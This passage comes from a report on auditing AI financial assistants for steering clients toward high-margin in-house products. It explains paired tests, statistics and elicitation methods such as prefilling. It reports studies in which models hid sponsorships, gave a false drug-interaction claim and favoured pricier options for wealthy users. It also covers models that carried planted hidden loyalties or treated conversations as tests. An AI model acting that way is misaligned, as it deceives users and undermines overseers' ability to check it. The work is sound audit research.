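Of the original 6 points, 1 was there before fine-tuning and 1 matches a general shift toward familiar names. The other 4 are specific to the firm, but they may come from name frequency rather than margin, because the firm's records probably mention its own name far more than any other. As with the retailer's house brand, testing a low-margin in-house product would help separate the two explanations.

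### Counting the pairs that disagree

The 6 points could come from 400 name swaps with these results, where a win means that the assistant recommended the in-house fund.

| | Wins under the other name | Loses under the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Wins under its own name | 180 | 52 |
| Loses under its own name | 28 | 140 |

The in-house fund wins 232 times under its own name (58%) and 208 times under the other name (52%). In 320 pairs the result is the same either way, so those pairs can't show which name the assistant favors. McNemar's test uses only the 80 that disagree. If the name made no difference, they should split about 40 to 40. With b and c as the two counts, the test calculates

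χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (52 − 28)² / (52 + 28) = 7.2

If the name had no effect, chance would produce a value at least this large about 0.7% of the time (p ≈ 0.007). An auditor who ignored the pairing and treated the two versions as separate groups of 400 clients would get a p-value of about 0.09 from the same data and would probably report no clear effect.

When few pairs disagree, the auditor should use an exact version of the test, which treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss. Liu compared sales messages from an AI agent told to maximize commission with plain factual messages. One simulated traveler gave different answers in 5 of 143 pairs. All five favored the sales message, but five tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time, so even this result missed the usual 5% threshold. Liu then extended the test to 270 pairs and got eight disagreements, again all in the same direction,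 for a p-value of 0.008.

To decide how many pairs to run, the auditor needs the smallest effect worth finding, d, and the share of pairs likely to disagree, ψ. The usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level is

n = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − d²))² / d²

If 20% of pairs disagree, as in the example, detecting a 6-point difference takes about 430 pairs, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 3,900. An audit with 400 pairs would detect a 2-point effect only about one time in seven, so failing to detect one would be only weak evidence that there is none. An effect of that size can still matter, because across a million clients it would put 20,000 more people in the expensive fund.

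The controls need even larger samples, because each figure in a difference of differences adds its own random error. At the same rate of disagreement, detecting the 5 points added by fine-tuning would take about 1,250 pairs on each of the two models. Detecting the final 4 points would take about 3,900 pairs for each of the four figures. Using the same clients throughout may reduce these numbers somewhat.

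### Order, wording and repeated answers

A product's place in the catalog can affect a model's answer more than its brand does. Across Chu and Hou's experiments, position explained 6.5% of the variation in how models ranked products, while brand explained 1.2%. Allouah and colleagues showed their eight products in two rows of four. Their estimates imply that GPT-4.1 would pick the top-left product about 37% of the time and the bottom-right one about 4%, even if all eight were identical. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to pick products from the two middle columns.

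Telling the agents to ignore position didn't significantly reduce its effect, which also remained when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain list of product data. If Fund A always came first in the catalog, the auditor could therefore mistake a preference for the first item for favoritism toward the firm. The auditor can avoid this by keeping the order the same within each pair and randomizing it across cases.

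Model updates can reverse these effects. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top. The auditor should complete every comparison on one version and repeat the audit after an update.

Wording seems to matter less, at least when the meaning stays the same. Wu and colleagues reworded the system prompt for their flight-booking test twice and found no significant change in how often models recommended the sponsored flight. They pooled many models in that comparison, so an individual model could still be sensitive to wording. The auditor can guard against this by wording each request in several ways.

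Random variation in the answers is a bigger problem. Suppose the assistant's choice in a given case is random, with a 55% chance of Fund A. It would then give different answers to two identical copies of that case about half the time. If half of all pairs differed, detecting a 6-point effect would take almost 1,100 pairs instead of 430. The auditor can reduce this noise by running each version ten times and comparing how often the assistant picks Fund A, or by reading the probability of each answer directly if the model's provider allows it.

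Repeated runs don't count as new clients, however. If the auditor runs 100 cases ten times each, and answers to the same case have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 180 independent ones. McNemar's test would treat all 1,000 as independent and overstate the evidence.

A permutation test avoids this mistake. For each case, a program randomly decides whether to swap the labels "own name" and "other name" on all of that case's answers, then recalculates the overall difference. After a thousand rounds, the auditor can see how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. Liu used this method because the 143 pairs came from only 88 scenarios.

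Liu's study also shows why the auditor should decide in advance how to handle repeated runs. The main analysis kept only the last run for each combination of scenario, traveler and trip. Keeping every run would have given 409 pairs and changed the size of the effect.

### Experiments that put the incentive in the prompt

Most published experiments on AI models and commercial interests change what the model reads about sponsorship or margin. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a particularly clean example from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. Researchers gave 12 models 33 clinical cases, either alone or right after a real, clearly labeled drug advertisement. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of answers without the ad and 47.6% with it. In four cases, they went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it.

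The shift often occurred among treatments that were all appropriate for the patient, so checking the answers one by one wouldn't have revealed it. The models mentioned the ad in 29.9% of a sample of free-text answers.

Allouah and colleagues found that shopping agents were less likely to choose a product when its listing had a "Sponsored" tag. Those agents were buying on a customer's behalf, and the tag was part of a shop's web page. The effect could well depend on whether the model works for the buyer or the seller, so the finding may not hold for a seller's model.

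Wu and colleagues tested models acting on a seller's behalf in a flight-booking task. They chose the sponsoring airlines at random, so a general preference for one airline couldn't explain why most models recommended the sponsored flight. They also varied the commission rate and the user's wealth. Most models adjusted their recommendations to the user's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the commission rate.

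The researchers also looked at more than the final choice. In another test, the user asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, and GPT-5.1, with reasoning turned on, brought up the sponsored alternative about 94% of the time. When models mentioned a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average, although the researchers found no false statements about the flights themselves. Fund A could gain an advantage in the same way, even when the client asked for something else.

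These results don't describe how ads in ChatGPT work. Wu and colleagues put the sponsorship into the model's instructions, whereas OpenAI states in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads don't change the chatbot's answers.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on twelve models, including ten open models that the original study hadn't covered. Those ten recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with a range of 17% to 81%. On GPT-3.5, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the recommendation rate by at most 7 percentage points. The model seems to have responded to sponsorship but hardly at all to the size of the commission. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the result suggests that auditors should vary the commission as well as the sponsorship label, because a model with the objective of increasing the operator's profit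 should respond to how much the operator earns.

The replication also shows how easily such a test can go wrong. The team's first version, which they rebuilt from the written description alone, gave badly wrong results without any error message. The original study did not have these faults.

- The AI judge had a limit of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and used them all on hidden reasoning. It returned no verdict, and the sponsored rate came out at 4.7%, when the original results for GPT-3.5 implied about 65%.
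- Several models delivered their answer in a different data field from the one the program read, so it stored a blank.
- The judge could see the models' private reasoning, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the prompt. It counted this as telling the user, so the rate of concealed sponsorship came out at 3% instead of about 96%.

Even with the faults fixed, the measured sponsored rate depended on which model judged the answers. For the same 1,000 answers, the rate was 47% with GPT-4o as the judge, 65% with an open model and 71% with GPT-4o-mini. Requiring the assistant to name one fund in a fixed format avoids most of this problem.

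Maier and colleagues then added short requests to the user's message. The most effective one asked for a neutral comparison table of all the flights, followed by the cheapest acceptable one. It cut the average sponsored rate on the ten open models from 46.9% to 1.0%. In 465 of 1,000 pairs, the model recommended a sponsored flight only without the request, and in 6 it did so only with the request, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The table may have added little, because just telling the model to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule cut the rate to 2.4%.

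The user's request for a table lowered GPT-4o's sponsored rate more than an instruction from the operator did. The rate fell from 45% to 26% when the system prompt told the model to act only in the customer's interest, and to zero when the user asked for a table.

A client who asked the investment firm's assistant for a table and the cheapest fund would probably see Fund B too. But that request also tells the assistant how to choose, so an audit that relied on it would miss steering of clients who just ask for a good fund. The auditor could run the cases both with and without the request. A large gap between the results would mean the assistant can identify the cheaper fund but often doesn't recommend it unless the client asks for the lowest price.

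In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested how models respond as pressure to sell increases. They wrote 32 scenarios in areas such as health supplements, investments and travel, with catalogs in which the higher-margin products could do the customer more harm. The system prompt disclosed the margins. Each scenario had five levels of pressure, from a neutral prompt to one containing the line "Revenue is the only metric". One AI model played the customer, and another scored each conversation from 1 (the tested model protected the user) to 10 (it fully complied with harmful directions).

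The average score was 1.08 with the neutral prompt and about six times as high with the most extreme one. Under commercial pressure, six of the eight models scored 7 or more in 17 to 41% of scenarios, while GPT-5.2 did so in only 2% and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. In one conversation, Grok 4.1 falsely told a user on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions. The models were no more careful when the possible harm was severe.

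The instructions changed along with the pressure across the five levels, so the scores don't isolate the effect of margin. The most extreme prompt also told the model to leave out warnings that might put customers off, so a high score partly reflects obedience to that instruction. To isolate the effect, the researchers would have to keep the instructions the same and swap the margin amounts between products.

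These experiments all measure how a model reacts to a commercial incentive it can see. The investment firm's assistant sees no such incentive, so it could pass them all and still recommend Fund A to 70% of clients. A bad score wouldn't show that a model had learned to steer clients from sales data either, since the models in these studies did badly without any training on an operator's sales records.

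## Comparing the advice given to matched users

In a paired-user test, the tester has two people with the same need consult the same assistant and compares the advice they get. The two differ in one trait, such as wealth or investing experience. Because the tester doesn't change the products, the test doesn't require access to the catalog, the system prompt or the firm's records. A journalist or a consumer group can run it on the live service with ordinary accounts.

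### Testers in housing and finance

Testers in American communities began working in pairs in the 1950s to expose racial discrimination in housing, as Turner and James (2015) recount in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*. The two testers in each pair asked the same housing provider about the same type of home. They presented similar incomes and requirements, so race was the only obvious difference between them, and each separately recorded what happened.

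In 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) ran the first national study, with 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas. HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979) reports that about 300 white and 300 Black testers took part. At that time agents quite often told Black testers that nothing was available. By 2012, minority testers were generally as likely as white testers to get an appointment and hear about at least one home, but agents told them about and showed them fewer homes. Someone testing an AI assistant should therefore record which fund it recommends, which others it mentions, in what order and with what warnings.

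Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, applied the method to financial advisers. They trained testers to pose as clients and gave them different portfolios to bring to the meeting. Some portfolios contained a mistake that suited the adviser's financial interests, such as buying whatever had recently risen in price. Others conflicted with those interests, such as those holding index funds with very low fees.

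The advisers encouraged clients to chase returns. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. An AI assistant trained on such meetings could learn to do the same.

### Matched accounts on shopping sites

*Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (Hannak, Soeller and colleagues, 2014) tested ten large American retailers and six travel sites for price discrimination and price steering. Price discrimination is charging people different prices for the same product. Price steering is showing some people more expensive products, or ranking those products higher for them. An assistant that only gives advice can't change a fund's fee, so price steering is the closer comparison.

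The researchers recruited 300 people and ran a fixed set of searches in the participants' browsers, with any cookies the sites had already stored. Each time, a server sent two copies of the same search from fresh browsers at the same moment. Any difference between the two fresh browsers' results was random variation. If the participant's results differed from a fresh browser's by more than that, the site was personalizing them. Four retailers and five travel sites did so in some form. One participant saw a price of $633 for a hotel that cost $565 in both fresh browsers.

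To measure price steering, the researchers scored how close to the top of the page the expensive products appeared:

score = p₁ + p₂/log₂(2) + p₃/log₂(3) + … + pₖ/log₂(k)

Here p₁ is the price of the first product listed, p₂ the price of the second, and so on. They divided each page's score by the highest score its products could give in any order. For example, three hotels at $300, $200 and $100 score 563 with the most expensive first and 489 with the cheapest first, so the cheapest-first page gets 489/563, or 0.87. If one user's pages regularly score higher than the control's, the site is showing that user more expensive products near the top.

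Real people differ in too many ways to show which trait a site responds to. The researchers therefore set up automated browsers and accounts that differed in one feature at a time, plus a duplicate of one of them. Home Depot placed more expensive products near the top for mobile browsers. Priceline reordered hotels based on a user's past clicks or bookings, but the new order had no clear relation to price.

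On Expedia, two browsers with identical settings never got the same results, because the site was randomly assigning visitors to one of three groups as an experiment. Two of the groups saw more expensive hotels near the top of the results. Without the duplicate browser, the researchers could easily have blamed the difference on the choice of browser or operating system. Expedia's managers later confirmed that the company ran extensive experiments of this kind.

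### Setting up the test

Investing experience is a useful trait to vary when testing the investment firm's assistant, because it might affect how easily the firm can sell a client a fund but doesn't affect which fund the client needs. One client writes that this is their first investment, and the other writes that they have invested for years. Both want to put $10,000 into the broad stock market for retirement, so Fund B is better for both. An assistant that learned to mention Fund B mainly to clients who ask about fees may offer it less often to people who sound new to investing.

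A test with matched users has to convey to the assistant the trait that differs between them. *Investigating Misinformation in Online Marketplaces* (2020), an audit of Amazon, notes that the site's account settings had no place to enter age or gender. A tester who wants to vary age on such a site has to convey it through behavior or conversation.

The tester then writes several hundred pairs of scripts that differ only in the sentence about experience. The scripts also need prepared answers to questions such as "How would you feel if the market fell?", because the assistant may ask one client something it doesn't ask the other. Both clients should give the same answer to the same question.

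If the service remembers its users, the accounts may need histories too. Hannak and colleagues created six accounts on each travel site they tested this way and built up a history for four of them over a week. Every night, one account clicked on the most expensive hotel, another clicked on the cheapest, and two others booked rooms, at average prices of $329 and $108. The remaining two did nothing and served as controls. The researchers chose rooms that guests pay for on arrival and canceled the bookings afterward. For the investment firm, the history could consist of earlier chats or visits to pages about particular funds.

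Both members of a pair should ask at the same moment, since the firm could change its prompt or model between conversations. Each pair also needs fresh accounts, or copies with identical histories, so that an earlier test can't influence a later one. Audits of Google Search found that one search could affect another made within 11 minutes, and an assistant with a memory could carry information over for much longer.

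Finally, the tester runs control pairs, in which both clients are identical. *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (2021) took the same precaution on Amazon, giving each control account a twin and counting a difference as personalization only if it exceeded the difference between twins.

### From differences to revenue

Suppose the tester runs 500 test pairs and 500 control pairs, and counts a pair as different if the assistant recommends Fund A to one client and Fund B to the other. The recommendations differ in 60 control pairs (12%) and 95 test pairs (19%).

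excess = 19% − 12% = 7 points

standard error = √(0.12 × 0.88/500 + 0.19 × 0.81/500) ≈ 2.3 points

95% interval = 7 ± 1.96 × 2.3, or about 2.5 to 11.5 points

The interval doesn't include zero, so experience probably affects the advice. A tester without control pairs might have blamed experience for all 19%, when most of it was chance. (The formulas for choosing a sample size are similar to those for product swaps.)

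Half of the control pairs should consist of two beginners and half of two experienced investors. Suppose an assistant recommends Fund A to beginners half the time, at random, and never to experienced investors. Its recommendations would differ in 50% of the test pairs, but also in 50% of the beginner pairs. A tester who used only beginners as controls would see no difference between the two rates, even though beginners were getting much worse advice. Recommendations would never differ within pairs of experienced investors, so including them would lower the control rate to 25%, below the test rate.

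The tester next checks which user got the worse fund in each differing pair, since the excess doesn't show this. Suppose the beginner got Fund A in 70 of the 95 differing pairs and the experienced investor got it in the other 25. The firm keeps $65 a year more from Fund A than from Fund B, so if everyone followed the advice, it would earn 45 × $65, or $2,925 a year, more from the 500 beginners than from the 500 experienced investors. If the pairs had split 48 to 47, experience would still seem to change the advice, but the firm would earn almost nothing extra from it. An outsider usually doesn't know the firm's margins and would have to use published fees as a rough substitute.

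Housing researchers have long debated how to report such results. The gross measure is the share of all pairs in which one group did worse, here 70 out of 500, or 14%. The net measure subtracts the pairs that went the other way, which leaves 9%. Turner and James write that most researchers think the gross figure overstates discrimination, because some of those cases result from chance. For instance, an agent in a hurry to get home may show the last customer of the day fewer apartments.

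HUD's study in 2000 checked this with a small number of three-person tests, in which two testers were the same race. The treatment of those two differed so much that most, and perhaps all, of the cases favoring the minority tester looked random. The invented figures fit that explanation, since at a control rate of 12%, chance would produce about 30 differences in each direction, and only 25 pairs favored the beginner.

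Comparing more features of each answer makes it more likely that at least one will differ by chance. If a tester compares five features, and each independently differs by chance in 12% of identical pairs, about 47% of those pairs will differ in at least one feature. The tester should therefore choose one main outcome in advance, such as the recommended fund, and treat the others as supporting evidence.

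### More expensive flights for wealthier users

Researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University have run by far the largest test of this kind on language models, covering 13 models in about 325,000 trials (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026, *Et Tu, Brute?*). Each model acted as a personal agent, an assistant that works for the user and can look up the user's private information. It had to recommend five flights, health insurance plans or graduate programs from a fixed list of 200.

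The researchers invented 32 users, all named Alex, who covered every combination of five two-way traits: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighborhood. This gave them 16 pairs that differed only in finances. Their main measure was

gap = average price recommended to wealthy users − average price recommended to low-income users

To test whether chance could explain a gap, the researchers reversed the sign of the price difference in some of the 16 pairs and recalculated the average. They did this for all 65,536 possible combinations of signs and counted how many gave a gap at least as large as the real one.

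Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category with usable data. The table shows the gap in flight prices for three models, averaged over requests ranging from "Find me a flight" to "Find the cheapest".

| What the agent could read | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full profile | $107 | $198 | $177 |
| The profile without finances | −$11 | $4 | $17 |
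| The profile without employment | $117 | $224 | $197 |
| Only the subject lines of ten emails | $1 | −$2 | −$1 |
| Two of the emails | $68 | $248 | $175 |
| All ten emails | $23 | $59 | $91 |

Hiding financial details almost eliminated the gap, so the models were responding to wealth itself. Hiding employment didn't narrow the gap, and on health insurance it raised GPT-5.5's gap from $122 to $171 a month. The models also inferred wealth from emails about other matters. For example, the email titled "Your Annual Tax Filing" mentioned capital gains of $847,000 in one inbox and wages of $31,400 in the other.

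A gap can arise because wealthy users get more expensive recommendations or because low-income users get cheaper ones. The researchers separated the two effects by also running the agents with no personal information about the user. Compared with that baseline, flights recommended to wealthy users cost $85 more on average, and those recommended to low-income users cost $51 less. Insurance cost $172 more a month for wealthy users and $14 less for low-income users, so most of that gap came from more expensive recommendations to the wealthy. A tester of the investment firm's assistant could likewise add a client who says nothing about experience as a baseline.

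Not every model that found the financial details used them. GPT-5-nano looked them up, but its gap on flights was only $13.

### Steering or a guess at what the user wants

None of these agents worked for an airline or earned a commission, so the gaps aren't direct evidence of learned steering. An agent might reasonably guess that a wealthy traveler would pay for a nonstop flight or a better seat. The researchers accept this and don't claim that the expensive recommendations made users worse off in general.

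That defense is much weaker when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to low-income users, a gap of $208. The gaps for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were only $21 and $20. Each price is an average of five recommendations, so gaps that small could come from the lower-ranked ones even if the top recommendation was the cheapest flight. Responses to wealthy users rarely mentioned that price had been weighed against anything else. Giving an exact price limit worked better than asking for the "cheapest" flight and nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

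An operator can still profit when a model bases its recommendations on a guess about the user's budget. In Maier and colleagues' flight-booking trials, the commission rate hardly affected whether GPT-3.5 recommended the sponsored flight, but the user's wealth affected it strongly. Because the sponsored flight is also the expensive one, a model like this could earn its operator more from wealthy users without responding much to the operator's interest.

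A tester can separate the two explanations by choosing products carefully. With Fund A and Fund B, no difference in taste could justify the expensive choice. Where products differ in quality, the tester can check whether the assistant mentions all expensive products more often to wealthy clients or only the firm's own. If it recommends expensive outside funds to them just as often, it is probably guessing at their budget. If it favors only the in-house funds, the operator's revenue becomes a more likely explanation, although a habit tied to the firm's name could produce the same result.

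Some client traits should change the advice. A client who retires next year and one who retires in thirty years usually need different investments, so giving them different advice is not a sign of a problem. Even wealth can matter because of taxes. The tester has to show that the trait is irrelevant to the choice, or compare each client's advice with a suitability benchmark.

### Steering that affects everyone equally

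A paired-user test can't detect steering that applies equally to everyone. If the assistant recommends Fund A to every client, no pair will differ, and the excess will be zero. The excess will also be zero if the assistant recommends Fund A to each client with a 70% probability, because test pairs and control pairs would both differ in 42% of cases. The firm would appear to treat its clients fairly.

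This is a serious weakness, because a model can easily learn to steer all users the same way, as the model trained on purchases did. Comparing one shopper with another could also miss the chatbots' general tendency to favor expensive brands, which ProMarket described.

If an assistant gave worse advice to beginners, the firm could pass the test by having it recommend Fund A to experienced investors too, without improving its advice to beginners.

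Mullainathan and colleagues gave their testers portfolios, and a similar approach could catch uniform steering. A tester could tell the assistant that they already own Fund B and ask whether to change anything. Advice to switch to Fund A would be bad regardless of what other clients heard, so the tester wouldn't need a second client for comparison. The tester should also report how often the assistant recommends Fund A overall, since a high share can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the differences between pairs.

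### Realistic users and access to the service

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) warns that invented users controlled by fixed scripts can be "flat", with predictable behavior that limits what the findings reveal about real people. It proposes using AI agents instead, because agents can behave in more varied ways.

A simple profile can also exaggerate an effect. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails, it read both financial ones in 97% of trials, and its gap was nearly twice as large as when it could open all ten. A real inbox may contain thousands of messages, most of which have nothing to do with money. Priyanshu and colleagues also acknowledge that using only two levels of wealth may make the signal unrealistically clear.

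*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that models value the same travel features differently depending on whether they receive a description of the user, examples, or both. A tester should therefore convey the user's trait in several ways and check whether the result holds.

Testing the model alone may not be enough. *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (The News International, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the Cisco and Carnegie Mellon study by saying that the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product. Testing the live service avoids this objection but requires access to it.

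Housing testers have strong legal protection in the United States. The Supreme Court has ruled that testing doesn't place an inappropriate burden on housing agents, and Congress gave everyone a right to truthful information about available homes. People who test an AI assistant may have no comparable protection, and the site's terms may forbid fake accounts or automated use. For example, Stoltz (2026) reports in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers. A tester who used an agent to build a booking history with United would break that rule.

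An investment firm will also normally check a client's identity before opening an account, so the tester can't use invented people to study advice given after login. The tester could instead recruit real clients, as Hannak and colleagues did with shoppers, and have them send prepared requests. But real clients differ in many ways that the tester can't control, so the tester would learn that the assistant treats people differently but not which trait is responsible.

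### When the operator recognizes the testers

An operator that recognizes testers can give them better advice than it gives everyone else. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. If the investment firm's assistant recommended Fund B to every suspected tester, both users in each test or control pair would get the same recommendation, and the audit would find nothing.

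Testers are fairly easy to spot because hundreds of new accounts may connect from neighboring internet addresses and, to keep the comparison fair, send similar messages in the same second. Hannak and colleagues spaced their searches a minute apart to avoid triggering the sites' security measures.

An operator can also treat testers differently without bad intentions. For example, a system that blocks bots might send suspicious traffic to a cheaper model or turn off personalization for it. The tester would then be studying a service that ordinary clients never see.

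A tester can check whether the operator treats test accounts differently by recruiting volunteers who already use the service. A volunteer and a test account send the same request at the same time, with the same personal details in the message. Suppose the volunteers hear about Fund A in 70% of conversations and the test accounts in 30%. The volunteers' account histories could explain part of that gap, so the tester would compare the volunteers with test accounts that have similar histories. If a large gap remains, the operator is probably treating the test accounts differently, and the tester can't rely on the earlier pairs as evidence of what clients normally hear.

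## Questioning the model and reading its internal activity

An auditor can also ask the assistant directly whether it favors Fund A. This takes almost no time or money, and anyone who can use the chat can do it. If the firm shares the model itself, the auditor can also read its internal activity.

### Why the assistant may give the wrong answer

The assistant learned its preference from 10,000 records of advice. Advisers don't tell clients "I recommend our own fund because it pays me a commission", so training changed which fund the assistant names without teaching it to describe the change. If an auditor asks whether it favors the firm's products, its answer will draw on other things it has learned, such as the many texts that describe AI assistants as neutral. It will probably deny any favoritism, and the denial could be wrong without being a lie.

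In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well models predict their own behavior. They ran nine evaluations on nine models, testing three of the models both with and without extra reasoning. One evaluation measured, for each academic subject, how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user objected. The researchers asked each model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

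| What the model saw | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models predicted their own behavior no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. With the exact questions, the average of other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behavior better (0.35) than its own prediction did, although averaging also removes some noise. The most advanced models showed no clear improvement. These results suggest that a model's description of itself is mostly a general theory of how AI assistants behave.

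The descriptions were also flattering. For harmful behaviors, the models' estimates were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in to an objecting user, whatever the subject.

Comparisons worked better than direct questions. When the researchers described two situations and asked the model in which one it would show the behavior more, the correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.22. An auditor could ask the assistant whether it would be more likely to recommend Fund A to a client who mentions fees or to one who doesn't. The answer wouldn't be good evidence of steering, but it could help the auditor decide which cases to test.

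### When fine-tuned models describe themselves correctly

Models are sometimes better at reporting a habit they have just learned through fine-tuning. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to make risky choices called themselves "risk-seeking" when asked how they decide between lotteries. In an experiment closer to product advice, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for the attributes of each option. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices.

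An auditor could similarly ask the assistant how much weight it gives to a fund's fee and to its issuer, then ask the base model the same question. If only the fine-tuned assistant's answer gives the issuer a large weight, the auditor has a reason to investigate further. But the firm's records are messier than Plunkett's training data because they mix the habits of many advisers.

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a model fine-tuned to leave certain ingredients out of its recipes. The model's compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but its score for explicitly reporting these constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference, since this model had to list its constraints unprompted, while Betley's models answered a question that already named the subject. The auditor should therefore ask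 how often the assistant would choose an in-house fund over an equivalent outside fund, instead of asking whether it has any hidden biases.

Researchers have also trained models to report their own behavior better. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) start with many copies of one base model, each with a different known behavior. They train a single adapter that makes every copy describe its own behavior, then attach it to a new model whose behavior they want to discover. About 100 of the copies followed simple decision rules, such as always buying the cheapest home, so a preference for certain funds may not be too different from the behaviors used to train the adapter.

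The adapter gave at least one correct description for 50 of 56 test models with hidden behaviors. But in 15.8% of its answers about models with other hidden problems, it falsely reported that they were concealing their abilities. An auditor using an adapter would therefore need to know how often it reports commercial bias in models that have none. When a behavior was in the base model before the researchers trained the adapter, correct reports fell from 22–26% of answers to 8–10%, so a brand preference that the assistant inherited from its base model would be harder to find than one it learned from the firm's records.

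In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) train an adapter using the examined model and its fine-tuning data. The adapter detected all seven behaviors they had planted and made roughly half as many false reports as the introspection adapter. An auditor with the firm's records could use this method, then check the adapter's reports by changing product facts.

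### Automated auditors

An automated auditor is a language model that questions another model. It writes messages as a client would, follows up on odd answers, starts new conversations and then lists possible problems. At the investment firm, a human auditor might tell it to pose as clients with $10,000 to invest and find out whether the assistant favors the firm's products. It could hold hundreds of these conversations overnight.

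Petri is an open-source automated auditor that expands short scenario descriptions into full conversations and scores them for worrying behavior. Its findings depend heavily on which scenarios it is given. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran Petri with 106 default scenarios and gave summaries of the results to a second AI agent, which was also questioning the models itself. The summaries lowered that agent's success at finding hidden behaviors from 35.5% to 30.9%. Many of the scenarios gave the model a chance to commit high-stakes sabotage, which had little to do with most of the behaviors in the test. The agent also questioned the models about a third as often when it had summaries to read. Someone looking for sales bias would have to write scenarios about choosing products.

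Automated auditors can use techniques that an ordinary chat window doesn't allow:

- In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the assistant's answer, such as "The fund I usually recommend is", and the model continues from there.
- In user sampling, the model writes the client's next message instead of its own reply. This can reveal what kinds of people appeared in its training data.
- In text completion, the model continues a plain document with no conversation around it, which may bring out information that it leaves out of its answers as an assistant.

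User sampling worked well on an AuditBench model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the model wrote users' messages, it invented people who worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different AI companies and identified the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs. The agent rarely identified it through ordinary chat. The investment firm's assistant might likewise invent clients who ask for Fund A by name, which would help an auditor who can't see the firm's records.

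### Knowing who benefits

Questioning works better when the auditor already knows whom the model favors. In a study of models with a secret loyalty to one politician, published in May 2026, Lamerton and Roger tried five fixed techniques on seven models. The techniques were direct questions, two forms of prefilling, plain text completion and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. The researchers collected 30 answers from each model with each technique.

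Without the politician's name, the auditors found nothing in 3,150 answers, even when they knew what triggered the behavior. With the name, their best result was 5 of 30 answers (17%), from directly questioning one of the models, and they still found nothing in 22 of the 35 combinations.

An auditor looking for commercial steering knows the likely beneficiary, the operator, and can use the firm's product list to decide which products to ask about. The politician's models were unusually hard to catch because they misbehaved only with users who held certain extreme views, whereas the firm's assistant recommends Fund A to ordinary clients. However, a single answer encouraging political violence is enough to expose a model, but a recommendation of Fund A looks normal unless the auditor compares Fund A with Fund B.

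Knowing the beneficiary can also produce false alarms, because any model may give the expected answer to a leading question. When Lamerton and Roger gave Petri full information about the politician and the trigger, their smallest trained model showed loyal-looking behavior in 40% of 20 audits, but the same model without the training showed it in 70%.

They therefore repeated the test on one model with four other politicians in place of the real one. With the five fixed techniques, the model showed loyalty in 18% of answers about the real politician and 4 to 8% of answers about the others. An auditor of the investment firm should ask the same questions about an outside company's fund, and ask the base model both sets. If the assistant admits to favoring Fund B as often as it admits to favoring Fund A, it is probably just agreeing with the auditor.

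### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when a conversation looks like a test, and its answers may not mention this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can help detect such cases. It uses two copies of the model, one to turn internal activity into a written description and the other to try to reconstruct the activity from that description. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, some of the descriptions indicated that Claude was treating the conversation as an evaluation when it hadn't said so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

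A model that has only learned to repeat the name "Fund A" could give better advice in a test than to real clients without trying to hide anything. A neatly written test request could resemble a textbook question about index funds, which the base model learned to answer with "choose the lowest fee". This could happen whether or not anything in the model represented being tested.

The auditor can check whether scripted conversations change the assistant's recommendations by replaying real clients' messages. Suppose the assistant recommended Fund A in 70% of its live conversations but in only 45% of the auditor's scripted ones. If replaying the clients' opening messages word for word brings the share back to 68%, something about the scripts is changing the answers, and the auditor should use real messages instead.

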